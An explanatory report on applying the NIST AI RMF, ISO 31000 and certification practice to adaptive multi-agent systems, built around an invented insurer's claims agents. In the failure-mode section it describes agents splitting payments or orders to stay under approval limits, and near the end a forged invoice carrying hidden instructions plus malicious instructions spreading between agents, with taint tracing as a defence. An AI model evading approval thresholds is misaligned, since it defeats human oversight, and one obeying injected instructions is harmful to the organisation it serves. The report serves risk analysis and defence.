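# Applying AI risk management frameworks to adaptive multi-agent systems: methods of assurance and their readiness for certification

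## What adaptive multi-agent systems are and what it means to assure one

An adaptive multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act on one another and whose behaviour keeps changing after release. A team of software agents that settles insurance claims can be one, as can a fleet of warehouse robots. Assuring such a system means giving people confidence, justified by evidence, that it meets a stated requirement, such as never paying the same claim twice or never letting two robots enter an aisle from opposite ends. Certification bodies have long done something similar for electrical equipment and other manufactured goods. Their practice relies on two assumptions that adaptive multi-agent systems violate: that a product stays the same after testing, and that engineers can assess its parts separately.

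Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence (SI)" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the new term keeps the old legal definition. The term already appears in titles such as *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, from NIST, the US standards institute.

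### Agents and systems of agents

An agent is a system that observes, decides and acts towards a goal, in repeated steps and with some independence from people. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, becomes an agent when the software around it feeds the result of each action back in, so that the model can plan, act, observe the outcome and try again instead of answering one question and stopping. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems, and notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have loops too.

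Researchers who work on robots and vehicles tend to define autonomy more strictly than "some independence". In *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision, and they expect an agent to balance long-term goals against reactions to events. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path to a destination that a remote operator chose. The looser definition covers that robot, as well as a payment program that waits for a human signature above a certain sum.

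A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another's behaviour. They can do this through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. Reid and colleagues call any such channel a link. Two robots that never exchange a signal are still linked if one can block the other's way. Several running copies of one design also count as several agents, because each works from its own context, meaning the instructions and recent history available to it.

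In an invented example, an insurer handles household claims with four kinds of agent. An intake agent turns each claim into a structured record, an assessment agent works out what the policy covers and how much the insurer owes, a fraud-check agent looks for forged or repeated claims, and a payment agent sends the money. Payment is the bottleneck, so the insurer runs four copies of the payment agent, which makes seven agents in all. All seven share a memory of past cases and run on one language model. The insurer rents the model from a supplier, which replaces it every quarter.

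Suppose a network fault puts the same claim into the payment queue twice. The first copy of the payment agent checks the shared memory, finds no record of a payment and starts the transfer. Half a second later, before that transfer appears in the memory, the second copy checks, also finds no record and pays again. Both copies followed their rule exactly. The double payment is emergent behaviour, which means behaviour of the whole system that comes from interaction and does not appear in any agent tested alone. Programmers have dealt with such "race conditions" for decades in software without AI, but language models add new kinds of failure because they pass one another free text that the receiver can misread. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one failure in three came from miscoordination between agents.

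The invented insurer is more tightly coupled than most real ones were in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations deliberately built systems of connected agents. Customer-facing work usually involved a single hand-off, often with only one agent active at a time, which leaves little room for emergent behaviour. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were the main exception.

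### Three ways of changing after release

Adaptation is any change in behaviour after release. It comes in three sorts, and they leave very different traces.

Change within a run occurs without anyone editing a program. Only the contents of memory and context change. Suppose the assessment agent misreads one policy and records a burst garden pipe as a covered loss. The next time such a claim arrives, the agent retrieves that case as a precedent. The fraud-check agent, which compares new claims with old ones, finds nothing unusual. After a month the mistake is routine, and the memory holds dozens of cases that support it. Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift and stress that each agent can reason validly from the information it holds while the shared record diverges from the facts. A single long task can have a similar effect, because language-model agents lose details or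 stray from their instructions as the context grows. Physical controllers also change within a run. For example, a robot may retune its own steering as its wheels wear down.

Change of a component means retraining an agent or replacing the model inside it. This kind of change is abrupt, and the insurer can date it if the supplier announces it. When the insurer's supplier switches models, all seven agents change at once. The new model may be better on average but still respond differently to instructions that the insurer's staff tuned to the old one, because language models are sensitive to small differences in wording.

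Change of population means that agents join, leave or acquire new links. Seven agents form 21 possible pairs. Adding a fifth payment copy raises that to 28, so even another copy of a familiar program creates seven pairings that nobody has tested. The insurer knows when it adds a copy, but it may not know that a customer has handed the claim to a personal AI assistant, which now answers the intake agent's questions. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may believe it controls every agent in the system when an outside agent has entered through a channel meant for humans.

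A new model has a new version number, and a new payment copy shows up in the insurer's configuration files, but drift in the shared memory doesn't change any version number.

### Risk, assurance and certificates

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail, such as the double payment. A risk is a failure mode together with its likelihood and the harm it does. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) takes this distinction from standard practice. Risk management means finding, measuring, treating and tracking risks, and a risk management framework is a repeatable process for doing so. Two examples are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) and the general standard ISO 31000. ISO 31000 divides the assessment of a risk into three questions: what could happen, what one can measure about its likelihood and impact,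 and whether the result is acceptable.

If the insurer pays twice on one claim in 10,000 and loses 2,000 dollars each time, the average cost is 20 cents a claim, and the managers may decide to accept that. Assurance concerns how confident they can be that the rate is one in 10,000 and not one in 500, which would cost four dollars a claim.

The word "evaluation" is ambiguous here. In ISO 31000 it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. AI researchers use it for a test of what a model can do, and certifiers use it for the testing, inspection and auditing they do before deciding whether to certify. A supplier who reports having "evaluated" an agent system could mean any of these.

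An audit examines records, people and practices against set criteria, and is one of several ways to gather evidence. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or an organisation meets a standard. A draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, ISO's guide to designing certification schemes, adds that the statement must come from a third party, someone who neither supplies what is being certified nor has a user's interest in it (ISO, 2025). A supplier's statement about its own product is called a declaration, and a statement that the certifier itself is competent and impartial is called accreditation. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. This seems right, because a certificate records a decision made under rules, and that decision can be correct under the rules even if they require too little.

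The subject of the certificate matters just as much. A product certificate covers a product's behaviour or properties, while a management-system certificate covers an organisation that, in wording quoted by BSI, the British standards body, "has policies and processes in place to achieve the objectives" of the relevant standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, the insurer could earn a certificate for the way it approves new models, keeps logs and handles complaints, and still pay claims twice. This kind of certificate suits an adaptive system because it remains valid through the quarterly change of model, as long as the approval procedure stays the same. But anyone who wants to know whether the payment agents work still has to examine the agents themselves.

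### Two assumptions that fail

A laboratory tests sample kettles, and the certificate covers the whole production run. ISO allows for this generalization from sample to product. It is sound as long as the factory keeps making the same kettle, and periodic checks on kettles from the shelf can detect a change.

Software strained this assumption even before agents, because suppliers update programs all the time. The usual remedy is to tie the evidence to a version and test again when the version changes. This can work when a component changes. A three-year certificate for the insurer's system would span twelve models, and retesting for each would be expensive, but the method is clear. The remedy fails in the garden pipe case because no version changed. The system that approved the claim in March had the same programs and model as the one that passed its test in January, but it behaved differently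 because of what it had stored in between. The insurer could freeze the memory to keep the test valid, but the system would then no longer learn from past cases, which was the reason for having the memory.

The other assumption is that an engineer can judge the parts separately and add up the results. This often works well. A builder can choose a certified valve for a boiler without repeating the valve's tests, because the valve does much the same thing in any boiler within its pressure rating. For agents, however, Reid and colleagues hold that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", and they warned in 2025 that agents that are each safe may be unsafe together. There is also a mathematical proof that this can happen.

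Good test results for each agent may not determine how well the whole system performs. Suppose separate tests show that the assessment agent and the fraud-check agent each miss 5% of forged invoices. If the two agents err independently, one forgery in 400 gets past both (0.05 × 0.05). If they share a model and miss the same forgeries, as many as one in 20 get past both. If they never miss the same forgery, none do. The test results are consistent with all three cases because they don't show how the agents' errors overlap.

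Evidence on real models gives some reason to worry about the bad case. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from quiz-like questions and pairs of different models, so it does not transfer directly to forged invoices. But it suggests that agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it looks, perhaps especially for the insurer's agents, which share the same model.

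### What routine certification needs

Certification is routine when an assessor can treat the tenth system much as they treated the first, and the applicant can predict the cost and procedure. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, and the draft of ISO/IEC 17067 suggest five needs for routine certification. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces ISO/IEC 17065 clause by clause. Neither standard presents the five needs as a list, and there is little support in them for the third.

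The first is a written requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier measures a product against published standards and similar documents, and ISO recommends that requirements state outcomes, with limits and tolerances where these apply. "The system handles claims properly" is too vague to assess. An assessor can work with "The system pays no claim twice, and sends no payment above 10,000 dollars without a person's approval, at up to 5,000 claims a day and with at most four payment copies." The limits on daily claims and payment copies are an operating envelope, meaning the stated limits on conditions, permissions and population within which the evidence holds. People who draft such requirements for agents have had few examples to follow. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards offered little or no guidance on autonomy and uncertainty.

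The next requirement is a repeatable method, so that two competent bodies reach the same verdict on the same system. According to ISO, general rules let a scheme cover many products but leave each body to fill in the details differently, while very detailed rules give consistent results but can make the scheme narrow and slow to improve. Shared memory makes a trial harder to repeat. If an assessor sends 3,000 trial claims through the insurer's agents, those claims enter the memory, and a second assessor who repeats the trial tests a changed system. The method therefore has to include a way of restoring the starting state.

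Another element is known error in the method, meaning how often it passes a system that ought to fail. ISO/IEC 17065 sets no figure for this and refers instead to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which covers measurement uncertainty. ISO also lets schemes include decision rules for turning a test result into a pass or a fail. This is familiar practice for instruments such as thermometers. In the simplest case for agents, the assessor runs n independent trial claims and sees no double payment. A system with a true failure rate p would pass that trial with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 clean trials a failure rate of about one in 1,000 is still just compatible with the result. At 5,000 claims a day, that is about five double payments daily. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the trials are independent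 and resemble real claims, and that the system does not change.

The fourth need is competent and independent assessors, for which ISO/IEC 17065 sets strict rules. A certifier may not design, make or maintain the product it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients. The people who review the evidence must not have helped gather it, and a certifier must decline work it isn't competent to do. These rules protect the independence of people better than that of tools. For example, an assessor with no ties to the insurer might use a language model to grade thousands of agent conversations. If that model shares its training with the insurer's agents, it may overlook the mistakes they make.

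Finally, certification needs a rule for which changes void the certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the client to report without delay any change that may affect conformity, including modifications to the product, and the certifier then decides whether to assess again. ISO suggests that the scheme itself state how far a product may change before it needs a new assessment. The insurer can easily report a new model each quarter or a fifth payment copy, but it cannot report a customer's AI assistant that it has not noticed. The shared memory changes with every claim, so if the duty to report were taken literally, the insurer would have to send its certifier thousands of reports a day.

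A workable rule would define in advance the reassessment triggers, which are changes that oblige the operator to renew part of the evidence. One trigger might be a shift of more than two percentage points in the share of claims that the assessment agent approves. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 allows this, since it lets a scheme rely on continuous, automated surveillance between assessments, but it leaves the choice of threshold to the scheme owner.

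## Applying the NIST framework and the ISO risk process step by step

An operator usually records its reassessment triggers in a risk register, a table that lists what could go wrong, who is responsible for it and what would make that person act. The insurer can fill one in using the NIST AI RMF, which lists results that an organisation should achieve, and ISO 31000, which gives a sequence of steps. These frameworks work well until the insurer has to quantify how its agents affect one another.

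### How the frameworks line up

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and covers every kind of AI. Its four functions are Govern (assigning responsibility and setting policy), Map (establishing the context and finding the risks), Measure (analysing and tracking the risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result to achieve. Under Map 1.5, for instance, an organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. Organisations can choose among the subcategories and take the functions in almost any order, although NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then Map.

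ISO 31000 is an older, general standard for managing risk. An organisation that follows it sets the context, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates whether each one is acceptable, treats those that aren't and keeps the results under review. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, keeps these steps and adds guidance on AI, including typical sources of risk. So the insurer needs only one process, with the NIST subcategories as a guide to what each step should produce.

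| ISO step | NIST subcategories that matter most here | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Govern 1.6 and 2.1; Map 1.1 and 1.5 | Lists agents and links, names owners, sets tolerances |
| Identify | Map 4.1; Measure 3.1 | Looks for failures within and between agents |
| Analyse | Map 5.1; Measure 1.1, 2.3 and 2.4 | Estimates how often each failure happens and what it costs |
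| Evaluate | Manage 1.1 and 1.2 | Compares the estimates with the tolerances |
| Treat | Manage 1.3, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.4 | Picks a response and records the risk that remains |
| Monitor and review | Measure 3.1; Manage 3.2 and 4.1 | Watches for change and reopens entries |

The NIST functions and the ISO steps match only loosely in two places. NIST puts the first estimate of likelihood and harm under Map, in subcategory 5.1, whereas in ISO 31000 it is part of analysis. The NIST framework also has no separate function for the ISO step of evaluation. The organisation sets its risk tolerance in Map 1.5 but decides whether to proceed only in Manage 1.1. An insurer that skips Map 1.5 can measure risks for months and then have no tolerance to compare the measurements with. The framework gives no default tolerance, since NIST leaves that to each organisation and its regulators.

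### Giving the interactions an owner

Most of Govern concerns the organisation, and the insurer can largely reuse what it already does for other software. But when agents interact, it can be unclear who owns a failure that no single agent causes. Suppose the claims department runs the intake and assessment agents, the fraud team runs the fraud-check agent and the finance department runs the four payment copies. All three teams use the shared memory, but none is responsible for it. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, so the insurer should name an owner for each link as well as for each agent.

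Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems. A single entry, "claims system", would arguably satisfy the wording but would be useless for finding interactions. For that, the inventory has to record the seven agents, the version of the model they run on, the shared memory and every channel through which an outside agent could enter.

Two other subcategories matter more here than for a single program. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and an outage at the insurer's model supplier would stop all seven agents at once. Govern 1.7 covers the safe retirement of systems. If the insurer retires the fraud-check agent, the payment copies may keep treating the absence of an objection as clearance to pay.

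### Finding hazards in the control loops

Map 1.1 calls for a record of the system's intended uses, its settings and the assumptions behind them. The operating envelope of at most 5,000 claims a day and four payment copies belongs in this record. Other parts of Map cover third-party components and the impacts the insurer identifies, but none gives a technique for discovering what could go wrong between agents.

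System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a good candidate. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it from the idea that safety depends on control, not just on reliable parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for practitioners. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), it can anticipate hazards from software, human confusion, flawed assumptions and interactions between systems. The method has four steps.

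The analyst first states the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A presentation on the website of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. For the insurer, one loss is paying money it doesn't owe. A hazard that leads to this loss is having two live payment instructions for the same claim, and the worst-case condition is that the recipient keeps the money.

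Next comes the control structure, a drawing of what gives commands to what and which information comes back. Reduced to a table, the insurer's drawing has four main loops:

| Controller | What it controls | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | All seven agents | Set limits, pause payments | Weekly report |
| Assessment agent | Payment queue | Approve a sum | Past cases in the shared memory |
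| Fraud-check agent | Payment queue | Hold or release a claim | Past cases in the shared memory |
| Payment agent (four copies) | Bank account | Start a transfer | Payment entries in the shared memory |

In the third step the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: a necessary command is missing, a command is unsafe in the circumstances, a command comes too early or too late, or an action stops too soon or goes on too long. With the command "start a transfer", a copy might never pay an approved claim, pay a claim another copy is already paying, or start the transfer before the fraud check has finished. Duration hardly matters for a transfer, which is a single event, but it matters for the fraud-check agent, which might hold a valid claim for weeks. Four loops and four ways of being unsafe make 16 combinations,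 few enough to work through one by one.

The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could occur. In STPA, every controller has a process model, which is its current information about what it controls. The controller updates this model from feedback, and its control algorithm then chooses a command. The payment copies' algorithm pays any approved claim that has no payment on record.

In the double payment, the bank accepts the first copy's transfer at once, but suppose the entry takes two seconds to reach the shared memory. If the second copy reads the memory during those two seconds, its process model holds "unpaid", which is no longer true. The algorithm responds correctly to that input by starting another transfer, and the insurer loses 2,000 dollars.

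*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the crash of a spacecraft in the same way. When the lander deploys its legs in the air, vibration produces a false touchdown signal. The computer's process model changes to "on the ground", so the computer disables the thrusters and the lander crashes. Unlike the lander's computer, the payment copy received correct feedback, but too late.

The insurer needs a constraint on the whole loop. A copy of the payment agent must reserve a claim before it starts a transfer, and the reservation must block every other copy from paying that claim. Better instructions for the agent wouldn't prevent the double payment, because it already acted correctly on the information it had.

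The drawing also helps with slow change because it shows that the assessment agent takes its feedback from past cases, many of which it wrote itself. Once the agent misreads the policy on burst garden pipes, its own feedback confirms the mistake. The loop needs outside information, such as the outcomes of claims that a person has reviewed.

STPA produces scenarios, not probabilities, so the insurer still has to find out how often the second copy reads the memory too early. The analysis is also only as current as the inventory it is based on, so a customer's AI assistant that nobody has noticed won't appear in the drawing.

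### Six failure modes as a second checklist

An analyst who thinks in terms of commands and feedback may overlook failures caused by the peculiarities of language models. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, published by the Australian organisation Gradient Institute, describes six failure modes that can serve as a second checklist.

A cascading reliability failure begins when one agent makes an error and the next agent treats it as correct. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. At the insurer, the intake agent could misplace a decimal point in a repair bill and the assessment agent could approve the wrong amount.

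In an inter-agent communication failure, a message loses or changes its meaning between agents. In one of their examples, a power-grid agent reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a communications agent then tells residents to resume normal use. The insurer's fraud-check agent might write "cleared", meaning it found no matching claim, and the payment copies might take it as an order to pay.

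Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can both lead all the agents to agree on a wrong answer. Monoculture collapse happens because agents built on the same or similar models have the same blind spots, even if they never exchange messages, whereas conformity bias happens because agents see one another's answers and go along with them. The insurer might reduce monoculture by running the fraud-check agent on a different supplier's model, and might reduce conformity by hiding the assessment agent's verdict until the fraud-check agent has reached its own.

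Deficient theory of mind means that an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. For example, the assessment agent and the fraud-check agent may both skip checking the repair firm's address because each assumes that the other does it.

Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue separate targets at the expense of the whole system. Reid and colleagues describe an inventory agent that splits large orders into purchases of 9,999 dollars because anything above 10,000 needs approval. The insurer has a similar rule for payments, and a payment agent with a target for quick settlement could send 12,000 dollars as two transfers of 6,000, each within the limit as written.

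Reid and colleagues present the list as a selection, not a full catalogue. The list is limited to systems where one organisation controls every agent, which excludes the customer's assistant. The double payment also doesn't fit neatly under any of the six headings. Deficient theory of mind is the closest, since it can lead to duplicated work, but the cause was the timing of the memory. The insurer does better with both methods than with either alone, because it can find the late feedback with STPA and use the checklist to raise the question about shared blind spots.

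### From an estimate to a register entry

Measure 1.1 calls for organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. Measure 2.3 calls for results under conditions similar to real use, and Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring of both the system and its components in production. Monitoring the whole system matters because a payment agent that never pays twice when tested alone may do so when it works with other agents.

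The insurer can estimate the rate of double payments from its logs. Suppose they show that network faults put one claim in 1,000 into the queue twice, and that in one in ten of those cases a second copy of the payment agent reads the memory before the first payment appears there. Multiplying the two rates gives one double payment in 10,000 claims. The first rate depends on the network, and the second depends on the memory's delay and the number of copies running, so the estimate can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent.

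The managers might accept the resulting 20 cents a claim, but at 5,000 claims a day that comes to 365,000 dollars a year, and a fix looks cheap by comparison. Manage 1.3 lists four responses. The insurer could avoid the risk by running a single payment copy, transfer it by contract, accept it, or mitigate it by making the copies reserve claims. Manage 2.1 adds that an organisation should consider non-AI alternatives. Reserving claims is one such alternative, since a few lines of ordinary software can enforce it whatever the language model produces.

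Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the remaining risk. A customer who reports a burst pipe by phone and again online may receive two claim numbers, and the reservation would treat the two reports as separate claims. The register entry should therefore cover any second payment for the same loss.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The insurer pays twice for the same loss, because two payment copies act on one claim or because one loss has two claim numbers |
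| Owner | Head of claims payments, who is also responsible for the link between the payment copies and the shared memory |
| Measure | Weekly count, from the bank's records, of paired transfers with the same policy and date of loss; a person checks each pair |
| Threshold | One confirmed case calls for an investigation; nine in a week of 35,000 claims call for the full response |
| Response | Cut payment to one copy, which waits for each entry to appear in the memory; recover the money; find the cause before restoring the other copies |
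| Reassessment trigger | A new model, a fifth payment copy, a new channel for claims, more than 5,000 claims a day, or a memory delay above two seconds |

The measure uses the bank's records because the shared memory is part of what failed. The threshold of nine is based on the tolerated rate of one double payment in 10,000 claims. At exactly that rate, the insurer should expect 3.5 double payments in a week of 35,000 claims. If these occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and there will be nine or more in about 1% of weeks, so false alarms are rare. But if the true rate doubles, there will be nine or more in only about 27% of weeks, and the insurer has roughly a 72% chance of noticing within four weeks. A lower threshold would reveal the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms. Network faults probably also produce duplicates in bursts, which would make the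 real counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

Most of the triggers are dated events, but the memory delay can gradually increase without anyone making a change, so somebody has to measure it continuously. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, recommends that organisations regularly monitor a system's performance for drift and identify resources for managing systems that update themselves. It does not specify how much drift should reopen an entry, and NIST stresses that the Playbook is not a checklist.

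The insurer Allianz provides a practical example of risk treatment. Its Australian system, Nemo, handles claims for food that spoils in power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, it has seven agents: a planner and agents for cybersecurity, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit. Insurance News reported that a human makes the final payout decision. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the maximum payout requested is 500 Australian dollars in 95% of cases, and processing time for claims below that amount fell from about seven days to less than one. Human approval reduces the likelihood of a wrong payment, and the system's narrow scope limits the cost of one. Approval is weaker protection against duplicates because each of two identical claims can look valid on its own, particularly if different people review them.

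### Where the process gives out

Double payments are easy to measure, because the bank's records show every one and simple multiplication gives the expected rate. Monoculture collapse is harder to measure, because if all the agents overlook the same kind of forged invoice, the claims look valid and the count of failures stays at zero. To detect it, the insurer would have to plant its own forgeries or have people recheck a sample of paid claims. The NIST framework leaves the insurer to decide how many forgeries to plant and how closely they should resemble real ones.

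None of the 72 subcategories mentions interaction between AI systems, although the framework's executive summary names it as a source of risk. Measure 3.1 comes closest, as it calls for tracking "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". Here "emergent" appears to mean newly arising, which is broader than arising from interaction. An insurer could arguably satisfy the subcategory by reviewing new risks monthly, without ever testing its agents together.

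NIST lists the lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods as a challenge. It warns that laboratory results may differ from risks in operation, and notes that some risks may be latent at first and grow as a system adapts. Where no metrics exist yet, Measure 3.2 only calls for organisations to consider ways of tracking the risk. An insurer that writes "shared blind spots: not measured" in its risk register and another that plants 3,000 forgeries to measure them could therefore both truthfully claim to follow the AI RMF.

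NIST meant the framework to suit any AI technology and any sector, so it states outcomes and leaves the methods open. That is reasonable for a management tool. A test procedure from January 2023 would have predated most systems of language-model agents and might have aged badly, and honestly documenting that a risk is unmeasured is better than inventing a number. But an assessor needs a method that gives the same verdict on the same system, and the framework doesn't provide one. NIST also published no evidence with the framework that following it reduces failures, and left that evaluation to future work. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web version of the four functions, a revision is in progress, and other groups have drafted profiles for agents.

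Some tools do produce numbers, but for one action at a time. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a risk score of this kind. A language model, with human help where it is uncertain, rates an action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy or human oversight, in each relevant context. The score is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ_d u_d Σ_c p(c|d) · s(c,d)

Here s(c,d) is the rating on dimension d in context c, p(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension. Dividing by the total weight and multiplying by 100 gives a figure between 0 and 100. On their sample scale, an action that scores below 30 is approved automatically and one that scores above 60 goes to a human.

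Suppose two copies each make a transfer of 2,000 dollars, and each transfer is rated 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on five equally weighted dimensions. Both transfers score 20 and go through. If the insurer then introduces reservations, the risk that two copies pay one claim falls from one in 10,000 to almost nothing, but neither score changes if the rater sees one transfer at a time. No formula that uses only these separate scores can reflect the improvement, because its inputs are the same before and after. Satta Chiris and Mishra let users add dimensions for a particular action, and coordination could be one, but rating it would first require measuring what the other copies were doing at that moment.

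### What a self-declared alignment establishes

Some suppliers publish mappings of their own products to the AI RMF. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) covers its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling AI agents. The assessment rates 12 of 19 areas as fully addressed and the other seven as partially addressed. Microsoft labels the document an internal self-assessment, not a certification or third-party audit, so in certifiers' terms it is a declaration.

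"Fully addressed" means production-ready code, with tests and documentation, exists for the area. Microsoft names the files for most entries, so an engineer can check that the toolkit contains a kill switch, a log that reveals tampering, a detector for cascading failures and a method for dividing blame among several agents. The insurer could use the mapping as a list of available components. Microsoft also admits some gaps. For example, the toolkit has no formal way to evaluate a model's accuracy and does not yet check whether its own measurements are effective.

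The presence of a cascade detector doesn't show how many cascades it catches. The mapping reports speeds, such as a median of 0.011 milliseconds to check a single rule, but no detection rates and no failure rates for any group of agents. The mapping also can't show that a particular insurer has switched the controls on or chosen sensible limits. For example, a rule that blocks payments above $10,000 could work as designed and still let both $2,000 transfers through.

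The alignment with NIST is also looser than the scorecard suggests. Microsoft calls the 19 areas subcategories, but they correspond to NIST's categories, so each rating covers almost four NIST subcategories on average. Some headings also differ from NIST's. Govern 4 in the NIST framework concerns a culture that considers and communicates risk, and Govern 5 concerns engagement with people outside the team. Microsoft uses those numbers for third-party security and risk processes instead, and marks both as fully addressed. Software could hardly satisfy NIST's wording, which describes how an organisation behaves.

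Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, make a similar case for their own platform for running agents. They note that the AI RMF supplies the "what" and "why" of governance without prescribing a technical implementation, and they assign specialised security frameworks to Map, Measure and Manage. The platform includes a gateway that every external action must pass through. This would be a natural place to enforce the insurer's reservations, since two transfers for one claim would both go through it. But this is an argument about design, and the insurer would still have to count double payments to know whether the gateway stopped them.

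For an adaptive system, the most important limitation in Microsoft's mapping concerns Measure 3, the tracking of risks over time, which Microsoft rates as fully addressed. The toolkit records each agent's normal behaviour as a baseline and looks for deviations, but it keeps the baseline only in working memory and loses it when the agent's session ends. Suppose the insurer's assessment agent starts a new session every morning and approves slightly more garden-pipe claims each week. The detector would compare each day's behaviour with a baseline from that same day, so it could miss a month of drift. Microsoft recommends storing baselines permanently and gives the fix medium priority.

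## Extending the frameworks to interacting agents, and whether that is enough

NIST and a US bank regulator have responded to AI agents by adding to their existing rules. The additions let the insurer keep its risk register, staff and division of duties. These additions may be nearly enough for the insurer's own seven agents, but they help less once a repair firm's agent or a customer's AI assistant takes part, because the insurer can no longer apply many of the controls by itself.

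### The case for adding to existing rules

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank regulator, announced in *Super Intelligence* (November 4, 2026) a guide for examiners who assess how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC does not supervise insurers, but the insurer's payment agents do much the same work as a bank's.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It also doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of AI risk they are willing to take. It reasons that AI adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This makes sense for the insurer too. A duplicate payment costs 2,000 dollars whether a clerk or an agent sends it, and the finance department already knows how to count duplicates and recover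 the money. A separate AI risk team would have to learn how to do this, and the insurer could end up with two tolerances for the same loss.

The guide also ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. According to the OCC, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. So an examiner considers what an agent can do and how closely people watch it before how advanced its model is. Where a failure would do more harm, the agent may need less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

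The insurer could easily misapply this principle by rating each agent separately. The intake agent needs strict controls because other agents act on its output, even though it only fills in records and looks harmless on its own. If it turns a repair bill of 450 dollars into 4,500, a payment copy can send the larger sum without anyone's approval because it is below the 10,000-dollar limit. If this happens to one claim in 1,000, the insurer overpays by 4,050 dollars five times a day, or about 20,000 dollars daily.

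The guide allows for this kind of reasoning. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists interdependencies as one factor a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI. A bank may also document who or what can invoke an agent, and its recovery plans may cover outside agents that enter through the bank's own channels. An examiner could use these points to ask whether the payment copies accept requests from the intake agent, or what happens if a customer's assistant files one claim fifty times. But the summary describes no way to measure interdependencies, and it notes that the guide sets no enforceable requirements.

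When several agents share a model, keeping AI inside the existing risk categories can hide a flaw that affects them all. The fraud team might record missed forgeries as fraud risk, the finance team duplicate payments as operational risk, and the compliance team wrongly refused claims as compliance risk. One flaw in a new model could cause all three problems in the same quarter. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw, and it cannot be seen from any one of the three entries. The OCC suggests that its guide may help banks see how risk spreads between categories, but it does not require them to add up their AI risk. The insurer can fix this with little extra work by keeping the old categories and adding one entry for the shared model.

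Two frameworks written for agents offer more technical controls. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and Madkour, Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* a month later. Reid and colleagues draw on both for controls on links between agents.

The Berkeley profile compares malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent with malware. A compromised agent may reword the instructions before passing them on, much as some viruses change form, so a filter that looks for the original wording can miss them. The profile also says that an agent should trust no counterparty by default and should verify every attempt at access. The Singapore framework describes taint tracing, which means tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag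 attached at every handoff. It also covers mapping the data that crosses between organisations, and enrolling agents in a company's normal identity system instead of letting them borrow an employee's credentials.

These controls would help the insurer with a forged invoice containing hidden instructions to treat it as verified. If the intake software tags everything in the invoice as coming from the claimant, the payment software can refuse to act on any instruction with that tag, even after another agent has reworded it. Ordinary software has to attach and carry the tag, because a language model could drop it when summarising the invoice. Taint tracing and default distrust are established ideas in computer security, and engineers already know how to build them, which supports the case for extending the frameworks. But they protect against attacks and leaks, and the double payment involved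 neither.

### NIST's drafts for agents

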